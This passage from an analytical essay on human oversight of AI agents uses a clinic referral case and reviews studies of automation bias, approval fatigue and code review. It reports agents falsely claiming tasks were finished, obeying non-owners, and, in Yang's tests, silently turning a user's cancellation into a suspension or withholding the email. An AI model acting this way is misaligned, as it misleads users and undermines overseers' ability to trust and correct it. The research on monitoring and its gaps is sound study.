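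On the response-choice account, she gives up her judgement about individual patients. She still judges whether the system is working well, which may be a better use of her afternoon than reading forty easy cases. But if the log records only that the agent sent a letter, not why, she has little to base that judgement on.

### Setting goals and limits in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that people should direct AI agents before the agents act, because approving and watching are not enough. The person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must stop and ask. She later reviews what the agent did and revises her instructions.

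The clinic's manager might tell the agent to find each patient the right specialist and never to refer anyone to a surgeon without a scan. It should also give weight to a patient's wish to avoid surgery, and it must call her at once if a patient is losing feeling in his legs. In Baum and colleagues' example, the group leader might not have known how strongly she felt about students until she saw the week's refusals, and she could then change her instructions.

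To oversee an AI agent, a person has to be able to give it reasons that allow exceptions, not just fixed rules. She also needs records she has time to read, since explanations are useless if there are too many to get through. Her revisions have to reach the agent soon enough to affect what it does next.

On the outcome-control account, the manager gains the power to set goals, which neither approving nor watching gives her. She gives up the final decision on each letter, except where she has told the agent to ask. On the response-choice account, she gives up considering most patients' cases individually, but unlike in version E, she has thought about how the agent should treat them. Thinking ahead works less well for patients unlike any she had in mind when she wrote the instructions.

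Wood (2025) defends a similar idea for weapons, arguing that limits set beforehand can preserve control and responsibility even if nobody supervises the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control doesn't require a person at the final moment, but they doubt that the usual military procedures are enough. An official duty to consider everything relevant before using such a weapon doesn't make a general able to do so. She would have to consider its accuracy, the civilians nearby, its ability to follow the law, the risk of an enemy hacking it, whether her staff could switch it off in time, and how well they had been trained.

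Setting limits also achieves nothing if the agent ignores them. Baum and colleagues call the evidence on current agents "sobering" and cite a 2026 study that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents obeying people who weren't their owners and reporting that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. If agents can't meet the requirements, Baum and colleagues say, organisations should postpone high-risk uses rather than lower the standard. They also admit that written instructions and regular reviews can satisfy a regulator without changing anything in practice.

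They consider their proposal compatible with Article 14, but it is unclear who would have to carry it out. The article places duties on the company that provides a system, while the clinic would write the instructions. It is also unclear whether detailed instructions could modify a system so much that the clinic would take on the provider's duties.

The three arrangements work best together. The manager could set the limits, approve the few referrals that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and keep a way to interrupt the rest.

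### Responsibility without control

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even though she had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the people who built it.

The manager is in this position in version B if she has to answer for letters she tried to stop, and in version C if she alone takes the blame for an approval the system steered her toward. A working button alone would make her easier to blame without making the patient much safer.

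Gaps in responsibility can also arise between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. None of them has bad intentions, but no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires.

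Overseers may notice that they lack control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Their view fits Sterz and colleagues' definition, on which a person needs both causal power and adequate knowledge to be morally responsible.

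Baum and colleagues hold that the person who directs an agent owes others an explanation for harm within her area of responsibility, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen it. She owes it because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This doesn't mean she deserves blame, since she may be able to show that her instructions were reasonable or that she had a good excuse for a gap in them.

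That condition protects the manager in version B if people apply it. If she didn't choose the software, couldn't change its settings and didn't know about the dead button, she had no such opportunity, and the explanation should come from whoever did have it. Where the manager wrote sensible instructions and the agent ignored them, Baum and colleagues say that the provider must answer for what happened.

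They add that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and that deciding whom to ask first is a manageable problem of governance. This seems optimistic, because the patient knows the manager's name from the letter, while the supplier may be a company in another country whose contract limits its liability. A clinic that wants to avoid a moral crumple zone should decide the order in advance, and should not hold anyone answerable for something she has no power over.

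### One overseer's choice and a society's control

Suppose every clinic manager in a country has a working override button, a complete record and plenty of time, so each can decide what happens to each of her patients. If all the clinics use the same software, the supplier still decides which treatments the software proposes first, and this may affect how many people in the country have back surgery. No single manager can change that number much, and it might be nobody's job to monitor it.

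Liu and Xu argue that people should set the central aims of AI systems through collective choices about what their society values. Their example is whether a self-driving car should prioritize its passengers or pedestrians. They don't think programmers should settle this alone. Letting each passenger choose would also be odd, since the pedestrians would have no say.

Giving a society more control can therefore require giving individuals less choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, not a driver's eccentric reading of them. A health authority could require physiotherapy before most back operations. This would give the manager less power over each letter but give the public more power over how its health service treats bad backs. The manager could still judge each patient and ask for exceptions, so the rule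 need not damage her agency on the response-choice account.

Conversely, a government could decide by a fair vote to send every referral automatically. The public would then control the policy, but no manager would decide anything. Sen thought only groups can have this kind of power, and some members of a group may have no share in it. For example, patients with a rare condition may lose every vote about how the software should treat them.

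People in that position need a way to challenge decisions. Baum and colleagues say this requires readable records, but also a recognised right to object and the resources to use it. Article 14 gives powers to the overseer but none to the patient. Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person directing one or more agents. They say it needs more work before it can cover several people sharing the task, or an institution in charge of an agent, which is how most clinics would use one.

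## How well people oversee AI systems

A manager can have the whole record, a working override button and plenty of time, and still approve whatever the system proposes. Some researchers have run experiments on whether people still judge a case for themselves after a machine suggests an answer. Others have used company records to count how often people reject, change or stop what an AI system does. These two kinds of evidence need separate treatment because a person can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in versions B and C of the clinic case.

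### Accepting an answer because a machine gave it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice because a machine gave it, and to discount evidence against it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Researchers first described the bias in aviation.

Someone who agrees with an AI system's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, therefore discusses a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

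*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design with members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets. Algorithm aversion, or reluctance to take a machine's advice, was about 45 percent in both groups. The experiment didn't test errors of omission.

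Some medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

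A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and the group offered flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

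Automation bias may not explain all of that difference. A physician who spotted a planted error and relied on her own knowledge would still tend to score lower than one who had received the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that addresses this by including a baseline. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy below that baseline, so it did more than deprive them of help.

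The test for version C is to reverse the system's proposal for the same patient, and these medical experiments come close to doing that. The system in version C hides part of the record, but the physicians in the 2025 trial had each written case in front of them, so a system can apparently have some of version C's effect without hiding anything.

*BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment that is also close to version C, because the advice pushed people in a consistent direction. Participants without an AI system chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, while those who saw recommendations from a racially biased system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

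Advice can also discourage people from withholding judgement, which the Stoics counted as a third option besides accepting or rejecting an impression. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could consult an AI system with people who couldn't. Everyone could decline to answer any question. Those with access to AI advice were less willing to say that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The manager in version A might have admitted that a record contained too little information for a decision if the screen had not already named a surgeon.

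Effort also affects how well people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Version C relies on the same reluctance, since few people open its link.

### Experts doing their own work

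Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

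*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in a setting much like version A. The researchers compared clinical notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets, and they didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they would have caught its mistakes, because the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians.

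People may also keep their own view when a decision depends on their values. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the prize, which also resembles version A.

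Laboratory researchers can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because they know the right answer and can assign wrong advice at random, but they can't show how often this happens in a hospital. They gave wrong advice on 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six written cases, and a clinic would presumably stop using a system that was wrong that often. People have less reason to stay alert if errors are rare, but more reason to be careful with real patients.

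### Making people think first

Explaining an AI system's advice doesn't reliably keep people from relying on it too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice even when it was wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI system's answer, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do for single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked least well for participants who didn't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need them most.

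People also tend to dislike cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which the most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts for people who review an AI system's plan for a writing task. They assigned 214 participants to four groups:

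- one group identified the assumptions behind the plan;
- another considered how the result would change if a key step were different;
- a third did both;
- a fourth received no prompt.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to bring no benefit and may have been worse than asking one. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose questions by user ratings might choose the less effective one.

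If the clinic manager made her own decision for every patient before seeing the system's proposal, she would use up most of the time the system was supposed to save. She could instead do this for a random sample of patients, which would also show how often the proposals change her mind. This would help in version A if she had begun to defer to the proposals, but it wouldn't be enough in version C, because she would base her first judgement on the same misleading screen.

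### Approvals and interruptions

The best public data on what overseers do comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, edits files and runs commands. Until August 2026, it asked the user to approve each action by default.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of an AI agent changes as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was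 slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the clinic example, this is a move from version A, where a person approves every letter, to virtual control, where a person intervenes only when something goes wrong. An interruption shows that a person's decision changed what the agent did next. The 91 percent of turns without an interruption are harder to interpret, because we can't tell from the record whether the user was watching. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and users who distrusted it may have quit before becoming experienced.

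The agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, at least on complex tasks. This lets users weigh in on decisions they might have missed, but it relies on the agent to recognise which ones need a person.

Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built and found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Anthropic can't see whether a customer reviews the work afterwards.

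Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. They reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to disagree when they consider the whole approach. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, but it could also reflect the loss of attention to repeated requests that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

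To test whether people read the agent's requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

These testers had version A's controls, since refusing would have stopped the command, but most of them weren't using their judgement. Unlike in version C, the system hid nothing from them. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. The size of the drop after 50 requests is a reason to doubt any arrangement in which one person handles hundreds of approval requests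 a day.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests for approval with the automated check. It also reported that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users had chosen their own settings and may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the check caused the difference. The check looks for dangerous actions, and a safe action may still not be what the user wanted.

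### More work than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

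The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

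Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some of those changes may have been good enough to need no comment. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if she had run out of time to read closely.

Human review declined mainly because there were many more changes to review, and the company sent the excess to software. Reviewers didn't single out AI-written changes for less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review into the main program.

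The changes that a person reviewed resemble version A, if the reviewer read them. The others are closer to version E, in which the system acts without asking the manager, except that nobody has shown that the automated reviewer would make the same decisions as a human reviewer. The developer who submitted one of these changes still made a decision, but no colleague had a chance to stop the change.

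Measured quality didn't suddenly fall. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have been catching as much as people had, or the human reviews may never have caught much. But these measures can miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and the researchers couldn't assign the tools at random. The study provides strong evidence that output can outgrow human review, but its evidence about the resulting harm is weak.

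Public software projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI tool closed without any explicit review. Those from developers who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.

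### When the assistant changes the decision

In the cases so far, the person could at least learn what she was approving by reading it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes her mind and the assistant keeps following the earlier plan.

In the main experiment, 360 people imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The lead investor then pulled out $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies came from a script, which differed between six groups.

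| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questioned the decision without citing those reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier work | 59.6% | 59.6% |
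| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying so | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent the suspension letter, although its full text was on the screen. Their ratings of how inclined the assistant was to question their decision were no higher than those given by people whose assistant had simply obeyed.

Yang points out that having the final say over whether to use an AI-written text doesn't by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. The participants could have held the letter back or asked for a correction, and those who said it should announce a withdrawal got a letter that did. They fully controlled whether a letter went out but had much less control over what it did.

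Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Their position resembles version B because their decision didn't determine the outcome. Unlike the manager, though, they had approved the letter that kept their decision from taking effect. The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend the investment. If the letter had changed their minds, they were closer to version C. But Yang asked only after they had sent it, and 43.3 percent of people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension, so many of the 34 might have changed their minds anyway.

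The investment was imaginary, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, so the 75 percent figure is weak evidence of how often people would miss such a change in their own affairs. Before this experiment, Yang had tested six real AI models to find out when a conversation's history would lead them to override a new instruction. In one test, each model spent ten turns helping a simulated founder think about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that changed the decision to a pause or a delay, and in 45 it withheld the email. The test shows that current models can do this, but it isn't evidence that they often do, because the founder's side of the conversation was designed to provoke this conflict.

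In the last group of the main experiment, a person had approved every letter, so a log of approvals would have shown nothing wrong. If the manager told an agent to cancel a referral and it instead wrote to the surgeon to postpone the appointment, the clinic would find out only by comparing her instruction with the letter. Yang recommends that an assistant point out any important departure separately from the text and get explicit approval for it. But even asking participants whether they wanted advice reduced the share who sent a letter from 88.3 to 60.7 percent, so Yang would reserve such pauses for when the stakes are high enough.
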